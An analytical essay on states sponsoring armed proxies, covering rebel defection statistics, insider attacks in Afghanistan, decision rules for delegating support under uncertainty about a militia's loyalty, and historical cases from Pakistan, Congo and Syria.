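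Popovic (2017) argues in *Fragile Proxies* that rebel groups with weak central leadership are more likely to turn against the states that sponsor them. Their leaders can't monitor or punish the lower ranks, and local commanders have their own interests to protect. When the sponsor changes its policy, these leaders can't promise that their men will follow.

The doctoral thesis behind the article, Popovic (2014), covers 188 pairings of a state with a rebel group between 1968 and 2012. Popovic found 100 defections in press reports, books and other open sources. In 54 of them, the rebels disobeyed without ending the relationship, for example by refusing to fight or rejecting a ceasefire that the sponsor supported. In the other 46, which were more serious, the rebels stopped fighting, made their own deal with the government they were supposed to fight, joined that government, or attacked the sponsor.

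For each year, Popovic classified a group as centralised if one leader or council gave the orders, decentralised if field commanders modified those orders, and factionalised if rival leaders competed and often ignored the orders. Popovic then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a group was to defect, holding constant other characteristics such as its size and how long it had been sponsored.

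| Structure of the rebel group | Probability of defection in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 5% | 23% |
| Decentralised | 9% | 38% |
| Factionalised | 21% | 69% |

Popovic gives the yearly figures for a typical sponsorship in its fourth year. The five-year figures assume that the yearly probability stays the same. In a second model, which estimates how long a group remains obedient, centralisation also lowered the risk of defection, by 58% for each step.

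Pakistan's experience in Kashmir shows the difference. In December 2001, gunmen from Jaish-e-Mohammad, a group that Pakistan sponsored, attacked the Indian parliament and brought the two countries close to war. According to Popovic, Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, hadn't known about the attack. He banned several militant groups and then let them reopen under new names if they kept a lower profile. Lashkar-e-Taiba, which was centralised, complied. Jaish was split into factions, and two years later some of its members took part in attempts to kill Musharraf.

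Popovic also found that rebels who shared an ethnicity with the sponsor's government were about 2.4 times as likely to defect, although this result did not hold up in every check. This may be because they are popular in the sponsor's country and expect its support to continue whatever they do. The finding gives officials a reason for caution about treating a shared background as a sign of loyalty. Rebels trained by the sponsor had a 37% lower risk of defecting.

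Many defections stay secret, as Popovic acknowledges, so the data are incomplete. The thesis also leaves out sponsorships that lasted only one year, so it misses any group that betrayed its sponsor at once and lost its support. A defection is not necessarily evidence of a hidden controller, because a group might also refuse to fight out of self-interest.

The finding is also partly true by definition, because a factionalised group has more factions that could defect. But factions acting alone accounted for only 17 of the 100 defections, and the pattern remained when Popovic removed the groups that had split in the year they defected.

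### How sponsors can split a group

A sponsor's support can change a group's internal structure. Tamm (2016), in *Rebel leaders, internal rivals, and external resources*, argues that the effect depends on who inside the group receives the resources. If they go to the leader, he can reward his followers and outmatch his rivals, so the group tends to hold together. If they go to a rival, the rival can use them to challenge the leader or to leave with his own followers.

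Two rebel groups in the Second Congo War fit this account. Uganda backed Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo, and his group stayed together. The Congolese Rally for Democracy had two sponsors, Rwanda and Uganda, which came to favour different leaders. In 1999 it split into two factions, one aligned with each country.

This complicates the case for dividing support among five commanders. If they belong to the same militia, the state may turn a centralised group into a factionalised one, and by Popovic's estimates the yearly risk of defection would be about four times as high. But some of that difference may arise because sponsors that already distrust a leader fund his rivals, which splits the group. Popovic's figures can't fully separate these explanations, so they probably overstate what a sponsor would gain by centralising a group.

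### Insider attacks in Afghanistan

The American-led coalition in Afghanistan trained and fought alongside hundreds of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police, a small number of whom killed coalition troops. *Dress Like Allies, Kill Like Enemies* (Ahmad, 2017) compiled the figures below from public sources. The last column is the number of attacks divided by the number of coalition troops.

| Year | Attacks | Coalition deaths | Coalition troops | Attacks per 10,000 troops |
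|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 2 | 41,700 | 0.5 |
| 2008 | 2 | 2 | 51,350 | 0.4 |
| 2009 | 5 | 12 | 67,700 | 0.7 |
| 2010 | 5 | 16 | 130,930 | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 16 | 35 | 130,313 | 1.2 |
| 2012 | 44 | 62 | 102,508 | 4.3 |
| 2013 | 13 | 14 | 84,271 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | 7 | 4 | 28,360 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | 5 | 8 | 12,905 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 3 | 2 | 13,332 | 2.3 |

Other counts differ somewhat. IRE's *Portrait of an Afghan Assassin* (2013), which summarises a Mother Jones article, gives 22 attacks in 2011 and 48 in 2012.

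Even in 2012, there was only about one attack for every 7,400 members of the Afghan forces. If one serving member carried out each attack, a check as accurate as the one in the militia example would have stopped about 35 of the attackers and turned away nearly 33,000 harmless men. Yet the attackers caused 15% of the coalition's deaths that year and made it harder for coalition troops to trust the rest of the Afghan forces.

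Most of the attackers may not have had a controller. Pentagon investigators looked at 79 attacks between May 2007 and September 2012, according to The Independent's *US military blames many Afghan insider attacks on personal causes*. They attributed 38% to personal motives, 6% to infiltration (an insurgent joining the Afghan forces) and 14% to co-option (insurgents winning over someone who was already serving). The cause of another 38% was unknown or still under investigation. The insurgents' share was therefore between 20% and 58%.

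Other estimates vary widely. NATO commanders at first attributed 90% of the attacks to personal enmity and cultural differences, according to Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012). In August 2012, the coalition's commander, General John Allen, estimated that Taliban infiltration accounted for 25%. The Institute for the Study of War reported that an Afghan deputy foreign minister blamed infiltration for most of the attacks, and that the Taliban claimed responsibility for nearly all of them. Ahmad attributes at least 25% to infiltration, influence or impersonation, 14% to co-option and more than 40% to personal grievances.

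Each party had reasons to favour its own figure. Afghan officials preferred to blame foreign spies rather than their own soldiers, and NATO preferred to blame quarrels rather than admit that the enemy was inside its bases. The Taliban benefited from appearing to control more of the Afghan forces than they did, because every claim gave coalition troops another reason to suspect the Afghans serving beside them. Many of the attackers died on the spot, so often nobody could question them about their motives.

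The distinction between motives matters because vetting recruits for links to the enemy can catch only infiltrators. A man who joins in good faith and turns after the Taliban kidnap his brother would have passed an honest check. So would a man who shoots an adviser over an insult or an airstrike that killed civilians. The Associated Press (2012) reported a related complaint from Representative Buck McKeon, who called the screening "tragically weak" at detecting threats after Afghans had joined.

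### What tighter vetting changed

Twelve attacks in August 2012 killed 15 people. The American military temporarily suspended joint patrols. The Afghan government also began rechecking serving soldiers and police and discharged some for alleged links to insurgents, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

The number of attacks then fell to about four a month, according to a Pentagon report described by The Washington Times (2012). That was a sharp drop from August, but the average before August had been about three. Attacks would probably have fallen after such an unusually bad month even without new measures, so the monthly figures alone are weak evidence about whether vetting worked.

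Attacks fell by 70% from 2012 to 2013, while coalition troop numbers fell by only 18%. Tighter vetting may have contributed, but the coalition introduced several other precautions at about the same time. After 2013, attacks kept falling mainly because the troops were leaving. By 2015, the rate per 10,000 troops was almost back to its 2012 level. There were only five attacks that year, however, so one or two more or fewer would have changed the rate considerably.

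Ahmad reports that as vetting made infiltration harder, the Taliban turned to recruiting or coercing men who were already serving. They also sent fighters disguised with counterfeit uniforms and identity cards from Afghan markets. Impersonators often needed a serving member to lend them a card or escort them into a base. The check on new recruits did nothing to stop these accomplices once they had passed it.

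### The guard at Palmyra

On 13 December 2025, a gunman near Palmyra in central Syria killed two American soldiers and a civilian interpreter who were working with Syrian forces against the Islamic State. He wounded three other Americans before he was shot dead. US Central Command called him a lone Islamic State gunman, in a statement quoted by Long War Journal's *3 Americans killed, 3 injured in Islamic State ambush attack in Palmyra* (2025).

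The attacker was also a member of Syria's security forces, three local officials told Reuters. A Syrian interior ministry spokesman said that an evaluation on 10 December had found he might hold extremist ideas, and that the authorities were due to decide what to do about him on 14 December (Ali, Stewart et al., *Two US soldiers and an interpreter killed in suspected Islamic State attack*). A Syrian official told the Associated Press that the man had joined two months earlier as a base guard, and that his superiors had recently reassigned him because they suspected links to the Islamic State (Sewell, 2025).

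If these accounts are right, the vetting worked but the response was too slow. The ministry treated the evaluation as the first step in deciding whether to dismiss him, and he apparently kept his weapon in the meantime. Officials would have needed much less evidence to take it away for four days than to dismiss him. Suppose four days of a guard's work are worth 0.01 on the militia's scale and an attack would do 40 units of harm. Officials should then suspend him if they think the chance that he will attack during those days is above about one in 4,000.

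This is easy to say in hindsight. Nobody outside the ministry knows how many other guards it had flagged, and a new force that suspended a tenth of its men might be unable to protect its bases. Suspending or moving a suspect may also warn him that he has little time left to act.

The reports also don't establish whether he took orders from the Islamic State or only shared its aims. He would have been equally dangerous either way, but investigators could look for a handler's messages or payments only if he had taken orders.

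### Vetting the chain of command

Syria's new government has been absorbing former rebel groups into a national army. In the opinion article *Why disarming militias constantly fails*, Mohammad Taha Ali (2026) argues that a government in this position has to vet each fighter, his network and the command structure he belongs to. A fighter can put on a new uniform and still report to his old commander. Ali calls it "command capture" when an armed group joins the state but keeps command of its members. Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces are one of his examples. They became part of the state's security forces by law, but many of them kept their own leaders, political affiliations and connections abroad.

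Ali starts from Palmyra, which doesn't support the argument very well. By the official account, the attacker had joined only two months earlier, and nobody has reported that he belonged to a unit with its own commander. The Afghan record is better evidence. The Taliban pressured serving men through their families and tribes, and impersonators relied on accomplices, so checking men one at a time would have missed much of the danger.

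The calculation for a single commander also supports Ali's view. If a militia of fifty joins the army as a unit and there is a 10% chance that its commander works for the enemy, vetting the other forty-nine men leaves that 10% unchanged. Ali wants governments to vet commanders too, monitor recruits during probation, and be able to dismiss them without negotiating with their former leaders. He also thinks foreign partners should make their support depend on whether the government controls the chain of command.

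This advice seems to conflict with Popovic's finding that centralised groups are more loyal. But a foreign sponsor usually has to accept the commander it finds, and a strong commander at least makes his men keep the agreement. A government that absorbs a militia, by contrast, can put its own officers in charge. It may then be short of people, a problem Ali raises about Gaza, where dismissing everyone with links to Hamas could leave a new administration unable to provide basic services.

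The government could also break up the militia and send five of its men to each of ten other units. The old commander could then no longer order a whole unit to abandon the valley. But if he works for the enemy and his men still answer to him, the enemy would have people in ten units instead of one. Dispersing the men makes sense if the government mainly fears a mutiny or mass defection, but it makes matters worse if the main danger is one disloyal man with access to an armoury.

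## How can harm be limited when loyalty cannot be given a probability?

Officials can vet a militia's fighters and its commander and still not know how likely it is that the enemy controls them. Economists call this *ambiguity*, which means that the decision-maker knows what could happen but not how probable it is. If the officials give a figure anyway because somebody wants one, they are doing what Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises as "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support.

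Manski would work out the range of answers that fit the evidence. Suppose a state has supported forty militias before. The enemy controlled two, twenty-eight were free of enemy control, and ten broke up before anyone could tell. The share under enemy control is then between 2 and 12 in 40, or 5% to 30%. More records won't narrow this range if a quarter of militias always break up before anyone can tell. The range applies to a new militia only if it resembles the old ones.

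The state can't decide by expected value alone, because this range includes the break-even probability. Economists have proposed rules for such cases, and two are simple enough to work through here. The example leaves out the self-interested type to keep the arithmetic short, so the militia is worth +10 if loyal and −40 if rival-controlled. The break-even chance of rival control is then 20%. The state can give any share x of the planned support, and gains and losses are proportional to x.

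### The best worst case

Under the *maxmin* rule, the state chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of giving a share x is a loss of 40x, so the state gives nothing.

A Bayesian, who thinks that rational choice always uses probabilities, will object that this rule treats a remote danger like a likely one. A state that followed it would turn down a gain of 10 to avoid any chance of losing 0.01. It would also refuse every agent who might conceivably be disloyal, however well he did in vetting. Defenders can reply that such caution makes sense when the state could not survive the loss, but few decisions risk such a loss.

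Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) sets out a version that can take evidence into account. The decision-maker has a set of priors instead of one. For each option, she finds the lowest expected value under any prior in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. If the chance of rival control is between 5% and 30%, the lowest expected value of a share x is −5x, so the state still gives nothing. If the range were 5% to 15%, the lowest value would be 2.5x and the state would give full support.

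Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from assumptions about preferences, including one they call uncertainty aversion. Suppose officials think the chance that a militia is loyal is between 30% and 70%. One bet pays 10 if it is loyal and another pays 10 if it isn't, so each is worth at least 3. If a coin toss decides which bet they get, they have an even chance of winning 10 whether or not the militia is loyal, which is worth 5. Officials who used a single probability would never value the coin toss above both bets.

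The Bayesian can answer that the officials are still relying on one number. With a range of 5% to 30%, they act exactly as if the chance were 30%, and a nervous colleague can always argue for 35%. The officials can reply that the 30% comes from the forty earlier militias, whereas nothing comparable supports a single figure of 12%. That is a fair defence of the range, but it doesn't explain why they should ignore every probability below 30%.

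### The smallest regret

Maxmin does not count the benefit the state would lose by turning away a loyal militia. *Regret* is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded, given the militia's true type. Under *minimax regret*, the state chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the militia is loyal, full support would have been best, so a share x leaves a regret of 10(1 − x). If the enemy controls it, the state should have given nothing, and the regret is 40x. Raising the share reduces the regret over a loyal militia and increases the regret over a rival-controlled one, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

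10(1 − x) = 40x, so x = 0.2

The state gives a fifth of the planned support. It gains 2 if the militia is loyal and loses 8 if it isn't, and its regret is 8 in both cases. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula. If G is the most the state could regret after declining and L is the most it could regret after accepting in full, the smallest achievable maximum regret is GL/(G + L). Here G is 10 and L is 40, so the result is 8. If the commander insists on all or nothing, the state declines, and its regret could be as high as 10.

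The share to give is G/(G + L), which equals the break-even probability. If betrayal after full support would lose the state 400, the state would give only 2.4% of the support and could lose at most 9.8.

Officials who could assign a probability to rival control would never choose a fifth. If that probability is r, giving a share x has an expected value of x(10 − 50r), so they should give everything when r is below 20% and nothing when it is above. This all-or-nothing answer depends on counting every unit of loss equally. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) shows that people who use probabilities will generally split too if they give large regrets more than proportional weight. For example, officials who put the chance of rival control at 10% and minimised average squared regret would give 36%.

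Minimax regret can also be used with a range of probabilities. At a 5% chance of rival control, full support is worth 7.5, and at 30% it is worth −5. If the agent gets a fraction x of full support, the regrets are 7.5(1 − x) and 5x. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when x is 60%.

| Chance of rival control | Share under maxmin | Share under minimax regret | Largest regret at that share |
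|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0% | 20% | 8 |
| 5% to 30% | 0% | 60% | 3 |
| 5% to 15% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 25% to 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) defends minimax regret by arguing that a choice with a small maximum regret is nearly optimal whatever the truth is. This argument works well for a maximum regret of 3, but less well for one of 8 when the most the state could gain is 10.

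Bayesians have a more awkward objection: an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the state could also launch a joint attack with the militia, worth 30 if the militia is loyal and −200 if it isn't. The officials reject the attack as far too dangerous. But if the militia is loyal, the best option is now worth 30, so the regret from giving a share x rises to 30 − 10x. This equals 40x, the regret if the militia is disloyal, when x is 60%. The officials would triple their support because of an attack they have already ruled out. A defender can reply that regret measures how far the state falls short of what it could have achieved, and that the possible attack raises this standard. That is consistent, but it hardly explains why the militia should get more rifles. Officials who use the rule should at least agree on the list of serious options before anyone calculates the regrets.

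Partial support also has practical problems. If the militia needs half the rifles to hold the valley, giving it a fifth gains the state nothing if the militia is loyal and still loses the state 8 if a rival controls it. Such a small offer also worsens adverse selection. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) applies the rule to a planner dividing patients between two treatments, and notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often rule out a split.

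### Restricting the pattern of choices

A principal can also limit harm by restricting an agent's decisions jointly. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) studied a principal who delegates several decisions to an agent with unknown preferences, and looked for the rules that give the principal the best result under the worst preferences the agent might have.

Suppose the commander has to guard three bridges. Each needs between 0 and 40 men, with every number equally likely and no bridge's need related to another's. Only the commander knows how many men each bridge needs. The officials want to send each bridge the number it needs, and they measure an error by its square. Without his help, they would send 20 men to each.

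The officials could instead ask the commander to rank the bridges by danger, and send 30 men to the most dangerous, 20 to the next and 10 to the safest. Whether he likes large garrisons or small ones, he would rank the bridges honestly as long as he would rather put extra men where the danger is greater. By Frankel's formula, the ranking gives the officials half of what they would gain by knowing each bridge's needs themselves, and would give them 82% if there were ten bridges instead of three.

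Frankel proves that if the commander's preferences could be extreme enough, no looser rule has a better worst case. A looser rule might make better use of what he knows, but a commander who cared above all about large garrisons would use any extra freedom to enlarge them, whatever the danger.

The officials can allow more freedom if they know more about the commander's bias. If he wants the same number of extra men at every bridge, they can give him a fixed budget of 60 men to divide as he likes. Suppose the bridges need 4, 10 and 34 men. An unbiased commander would send 8, 14 and 38, and so would one who wanted ten extra men at every bridge, because neither can change the total. The budget achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

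If he has to staff each bridge before learning about the next, the officials can set a quota, a list of garrison sizes that he must use once each. The best list is about 12, 20 and 28 men. It captures only 31% of the gain, because he may use the largest garrison before he reaches the most dangerous bridge.

All of this requires the commander to want more guards where there is more danger. If he works for the enemy, he will rank the bridges in reverse. The average squared error is then two and a half times what it would be if the officials ignored him and sent 20 men to each bridge. The ranking still limits the damage a little, since he can't leave any bridge with fewer than ten guards.

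### When the circumstances are unknown

Frankel's principal knows how likely different dangers are but not what the agent wants. Two papers dated 28 September 2026 study nearly the opposite problem. The missing "prior" in their titles refers to how likely different circumstances are, not to how likely the agent is to be loyal.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent who always wants more of something than the principal does. Suppose one garrison needs between 0 and 100 men, the officials have no idea which numbers are more likely, and the commander always wants 50 more than it needs. The officials judge each rule by its average squared error at the need where that error is largest.

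Without using chance, the lowest worst-case squared error they can achieve is 2,500, an error of 50 men, either by letting the commander decide or by fixing the garrison at 50. Now suppose they fix it at 25 with probability one third, and otherwise let him choose any number from 50 to 100. If no men are needed, he picks 50 when he can choose, and the average squared error is 1,875. If 100 are needed, he picks 100 when he can choose, and the average is the same. Mixing the two methods improves the worst case because fixing the number works badly when the need is high, while letting him choose works badly when it is low.

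He and colleagues prove that the best rule has a default, a gap and a range, and here the default is about 41 men. The commander may never choose a number between 41 and 59, but he may sometimes choose from a range above that gap. The officials draw the limits of the range at random. This rule reduces the worst average squared error to about 1,665. The officials need the gap because a commander whose garrison needs nobody would still like 50 men, and he would take any number closer to 50 than the default. Since 59 is no closer to 50 than 41 is, he keeps the default until the need rises.

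McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, let the agent's bias vary with the circumstances. If the commander exaggerates only slightly when the danger is low, the officials should give him what he wants at those levels. At intermediate levels, each report leads to a different lottery over garrison sizes, and the more danger he reports, the less predictable the result. Both sides dislike unpredictability, so this discourages exaggeration without any payment. At high levels, where he would like more men than the officials could ever need, every report leads to the same lottery. For a constant bias of 50, the average garrison at each level of need is the same as in He and colleagues' work.

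McGovern and colleagues also find that a principal gains nothing by linking several similar decisions. This seems to contradict Frankel, but their principal doesn't know how the circumstances of the decisions are related. In the worst case, all three bridges are equally dangerous, so ranking them reveals nothing.

| | What the principal knows about circumstances | What the principal knows about the agent's preferences |
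|---|---|---|
| Frankel | How likely they are | In the ranking case, only that both want more in more dangerous places |
| He and colleagues | Only what is possible | The exact bias, or its direction and greatest possible size |
| McGovern and colleagues | Only what is possible | What the agent wants in every circumstance |

None of this work solves the militia problem. In all of these models, the agent wants more guards as the danger rises, whereas a commander controlled by a rival might want fewer. McGovern and colleagues do consider an agent who always wants more than the principal could ever need, and prove that the principal should then fix the decision in advance and ignore him. That would be sensible with a known enemy, but it doesn't help officials who think the commander is probably useful and possibly an enemy, and who don't know the circumstances either. They can still control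 how much they hand over and whether they can stop.

### What the right to withdraw is worth

Being able to stop later has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*. Suppose the militia will serve for two seasons. A loyal militia is worth 2.5 in the first season and 7.5 in the second, and a rival-controlled one causes a loss of 10 and then 30. If the chance of rival control is 20%, committing to both seasons has an expected value of 0.

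He and colleagues give the general formula when they discuss when an agent should seek approval. If Δ is the gain from going ahead, deciding after learning Δ is worth the average of max(0, Δ), while deciding beforehand is worth max(0, the average of Δ). For the second season, Δ is 7.5 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, so deciding beforehand is worth 0 and deciding after learning Δ is worth 6.

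Officials will seldom have full knowledge. The value of the right to withdraw is the probability that a rival controls the agent, times the probability that officials would notice, times the loss they could still avoid by withdrawing.

| Chance of noticing rival control after one season | Value of the right to withdraw | Highest tolerable chance of rival control |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 3 | 29% |
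| 100% | 6 | 50% |

The right to withdraw also helps officials who can't put a probability on loyalty. If they were certain to notice rival control after one season, they would lose 10 instead of 40 from betrayal, and under minimax regret they could give half the planned support instead of a fifth. But if the enemy has its militia serve honestly in the first season, as in Sobel's model, officials who judge only by conduct gain nothing from the right to withdraw.

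Weapons already handed over reduce the value of the option to withdraw, even if the officials do notice. Suppose the militia's rifles would let the enemy do 25 of the remaining 30 units of harm after the state had cut off support. Withdrawing would then avoid only 5 units of harm, and the option would be worth 1 instead of 6. The state can protect itself by delivering ammunition monthly instead of in one shipment. It can't do the same with the names of its informants, because a commander who has read them will still know them after support stops.

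Dependence on the militia makes withdrawal expensive. Suppose the state sent its own garrison home once the militia held the valley, and replacing the militia would now cost 12. After the first season, the officials think the chance of rival control has risen to 40%, so a second season is worth 0.6 × 7.5 − 0.4 × 30 = −7.5. A state that had kept its garrison would stop, but this one will carry on because stopping would cost 12. It won't withdraw until the chance of rival control passes 52%, compared with 20% for a state that had kept its garrison.

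A loyal militia can create this dependence by doing its job well. The commander also has less reason to fear a threat to cut him off, and an enemy that controls him will encourage the state to send its other forces elsewhere. If the officials were certain to notice rival control after one season, keeping the garrison would be worth up to 2.4 to them, even if it had no other task.

### When a small share leads to a large loss

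Giving the militia a fifth of the support limits the loss to 8 only if the militia can't use that fifth to get the rest. If the state hands over 40 of its 200 rifles, the militia might use them to seize the depot that holds the other 160.

Suppose a rival-controlled militia with any rifles has a chance p of seizing the depot and doing the full 40 units of harm. Giving it a share x then causes an average harm of 40x + 40p(1 − x). If p is one in ten, the minimax-regret share falls from 20% to 13%. If p is one in four or more, the state should give nothing, because even a few rifles would expose it to an average loss of at least 10, which is the most it could regret by declining. If the officials can't estimate p, they should assume that even one rifle could lead to the full 40 units of harm.

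A militia can use limited access to gain more without fighting. The state's public support might help the commander recruit men, collect taxes from traders and persuade other allied units to share their plans. He might learn the patrol times from one officer and the password from another, when neither would have told him both. Officials who set a separate limit on each kind of access can therefore underestimate how much harm he could do. They need to work out what he could do with everything they have given him, and do so again whenever they give him something new.

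This is still easier than judging his loyalty, because much of the answer depends on things the state controls. Officials can have their own soldiers try to break into the depot, and they can move the rifles if the soldiers succeed.

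## What happened when states relied on armed proxies?

Real sponsors have faced most of the choices in the militia example, including whom to arm, how much to give them and how closely to watch them. As far as anyone knows, none of the proxies described below worked for their sponsor's enemy from the start. Such control may be rare, or sponsors may seldom discover it. We can therefore learn more from these cases about proxies with their own aims than about proxies controlled by a rival.

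### Why states let others fight

A state that sends its own army loses soldiers, needs detailed knowledge of unfamiliar ground, and may have to govern whatever it captures. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, argues that a state can avoid much of this by sponsoring rebels. They know the country, local people are less likely to see them as occupiers, and they can govern after a victory. The sponsor may also escape blame. When Colombian forces attacked a rebel base inside Ecuador in 2008, governments in the region quickly condemned the border violation but did not condemn Ecuador and Venezuela in the same way, despite evidence that both had supported the rebels.

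In return, the sponsor gives up some control over its own foreign policy. In the 1990s, Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, was arming insurgents against neighbouring Rwanda. Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila's rebels, who overthrew Mobutu. Kabila then expelled his Rwandan advisers and began arming Rwandan insurgents himself. Che Guevara, who had worked with Kabila in the 1960s, had advised against supporting him, calling him "too addicted to drink and women". His warning was about Kabila's competence and gave Rwanda no reason to expect Kabila to turn on a sponsor.

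Jordan lost control of the Palestinian fighters it hosted in the 1960s. They set up checkpoints and collected taxes on its territory, and Israel retaliated when they launched raids that Jordan had not approved. After militants landed hijacked airliners in Jordan in September 1970, the government drove the groups out by force.

A proxy that ignores its sponsor is also less useful in negotiations. If the sponsor can't call off the rebels, the government they are fighting has no reason to offer the sponsor anything for doing so.

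By Salehyan's figures, 134 of the 285 rebel groups active between 1946 and 2003 (47%) had an open or widely accepted foreign sponsor. Observers alleged that another 30 had one, which would raise the share to 58%. Sixty-six states had sponsored at least one group. Leaving such support out of conflict data can make the world look more peaceful than it is. The standard data on disputes between states include only one between Nicaragua and El Salvador, over fishing, although Nicaragua armed Salvadoran rebels for much of the 1980s.

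Salehyan calls this evidence preliminary. The figures count only support in the first period of each conflict, to separate sponsors that helped start a war from those that joined later. But a sponsor involved from the start didn't necessarily direct the rebels, and some sponsors have probably kept their support secret. The figures also don't measure how often proxies disobeyed, for which Popovic's count of defections is a better guide.

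Sponsors can choose their rebels carefully, watch them, and punish disobedience. Salehyan points out that a threat to cut off support works only while the rebels still need the support, so a sponsor may give them enough to survive but not enough to win. The threat is also weaker against rebels who have several sponsors.

### Close and loose control

Some kinds of support make it easier for a sponsor to watch and punish rebels. A sponsor that shelters rebels on its own territory can see what they are doing and throw them out. Once it has handed over rifles or cash, it can only withhold the next delivery. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021), in *Indirect Governance at War*, call support "hands-on" if it includes troops, training, a safe haven or access to military bases, and "hands-off" if it consists only of things like weapons, money and intelligence.

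A state's support for a proxy is harder to hide when the state supervises it closely. Rwanda's army supervised the Congolese Rally for Democracy, and most local people came to see the group as a tool of Rwandan occupation. Sudan sent weapons to rebels in South Sudan without supervising them, so it could deny any involvement. But the rebels also used the weapons against rival ethnic groups, which Sudan had not wanted.

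Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl expected sponsors to choose hands-off support for rebels who shared their ethnicity, since the two would probably want similar things. They expected the same when several groups were fighting one government, because the sponsor could replace a disobedient group. When the government was a long-standing rival of the sponsor, they expected closer control because more was at stake. They tested this on global data for 1975 to 2009, which included 391 sponsor-rebel pairs. The estimates below come from their main model, which covers data only through 2000.

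| Circumstance | Expected type of support | Change in the probability of hands-off support |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ethnicity | Hands-off | +12.6 percentage points |
| Each additional rebel group | Hands-off | +1.4 points |
| Long-standing rivalry with the target | Hands-on | −8.4 points |
| Highest military spending compared with the lowest | Hands-on, according to earlier research | Almost +40 points |

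The effect of rivalry was weaker in versions of the analysis that covered a slightly longer period. The effect of additional groups was no longer statistically significant when Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl used another data set.

The result for military spending was surprising because researchers had assumed that states leave rebels unsupervised when they are too weak to supervise them. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl suggest that a powerful state can tolerate wasting some of its aid and has less reason to fear that the rebels will turn on it. Its threats may also be credible without officers on the spot. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the result and nobody has tested them. The data also cover what a sponsor supplied, not how much control it exercised, so a powerful state that paid rebels every week and stopped after any disobedience would count as hands-off.

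Popovic found that rebels who shared an ethnicity with the sponsor's government were more likely to defect. Sponsors may supervise these rebels too loosely because they seem to be on the same side. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl use India's early support for the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka to illustrate how a sponsor can rely on shared ethnicity instead of close control. The Tigers later fought Indian troops in Sri Lanka, and in 1991 they assassinated Rajiv Gandhi, the former prime minister who had sent those troops.

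Sponsors seldom switched between hands-on and hands-off support, doing so in only 40 of the 391 pairings. Most sponsors may have chosen well at the start, or they may have been slow to react to bad news.

### When another state hands out the weapons

A sponsor that can't reach the war zone may need a neighbouring country to deliver its aid. Karlén and Rauta (2023), in *Dealers and brokers in civil wars*, point out that the sponsor then has two agents to control, the neighbour and the armed groups receiving the aid. The neighbour may favour groups that serve its own plans, and those groups may disobey both the neighbour and the sponsor. Karlén and Rauta call a neighbour that shares the sponsor's aims a *broker* and one that pursues its own aims a *dealer*.

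Pakistan was a dealer during the Afghan war of the 1980s. The United States wanted the occupation to hurt the Soviet Union as much as possible while hiding its own part in the war. It had few intelligence officers in Afghanistan, and the overland routes that avoided Pakistan ran through Iran and the Soviet Union. Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, insisted that his intelligence agency, the ISI, handle all the money and weapons once they reached Pakistan. When a weapon required special training, as the Stinger anti-aircraft missile did, Americans trained Pakistanis, who then trained the Afghans.

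Zia wanted a friendly government in Kabul that would suppress Pashtun separatism and limit Indian influence. The ISI therefore shut out Pashtun nationalists and passed roughly half of the CIA's aid to a faction led by Gulbuddin Hekmatyar. He was fiercely anti-American and had a reputation for killing more Afghans than Soviet soldiers. He also had little support inside Afghanistan, which made him dependent on Pakistan and probably more attractive to the ISI. Commanders who fought more effectively, such as Ahmad Shah Massoud, received less of the aid. In 1989, at least 3,000 guerrillas died in an assault on the city of Jalalabad that the ISI had planned in order to put its favourite in power.

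The United States was paying for Hekmatyar's war, but Pakistan had far more control over him. Better vetting would not have solved this, because the Americans did not choose whom to arm. They had agreed to this arrangement because they had no other good way to get weapons into Afghanistan.

Zia knew how much the Americans needed him. He dismissed an early American offer of $400 million in aid as "peanuts". The Reagan administration later gave him arms worth $3.2 billion and disregarded Pakistan's secret nuclear programme. But the Americans gained little more say over who received the weapons, and they did little to punish Pakistan for favouring its own clients.

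From 1986, Zaire acted as a broker, passing American aid to UNITA, a rebel group in Angola. Zaire's president, Mobutu, shared the American interest in UNITA's success because Angola's government had backed rebels against him, and CIA teams worked with his officials to deliver the aid. Even so, Mobutu once cut UNITA off after a ceasefire he had arranged broke down, and President George H. W. Bush had to intervene to restart the aid.

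Karlén and Rauta acknowledge that two cases with the same sponsor in the same period can't establish a general rule. Nobody has counted how often sponsors use intermediaries either. It is also debatable whether Pakistan failed the United States. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, which the Americans had wanted most, but Karlén and Rauta think Pakistan's choices also contributed to the rise of the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

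### American support for Syrian rebels

The United States tried to keep more control in Syria. From 2013, the CIA ran a secret programme called Timber Sycamore to arm and train rebels fighting President Bashar al-Assad. By 2015, it reportedly cost about $1 billion a year. The Pentagon began a separate programme in late 2014 to train rebels to fight the Islamic State, with a budget of $500 million for 2015. *Disposable rebels* (Rolandsen and Selvik, 2023) examines both programmes using government documents, press reports and interviews, including some with rebel fighters.

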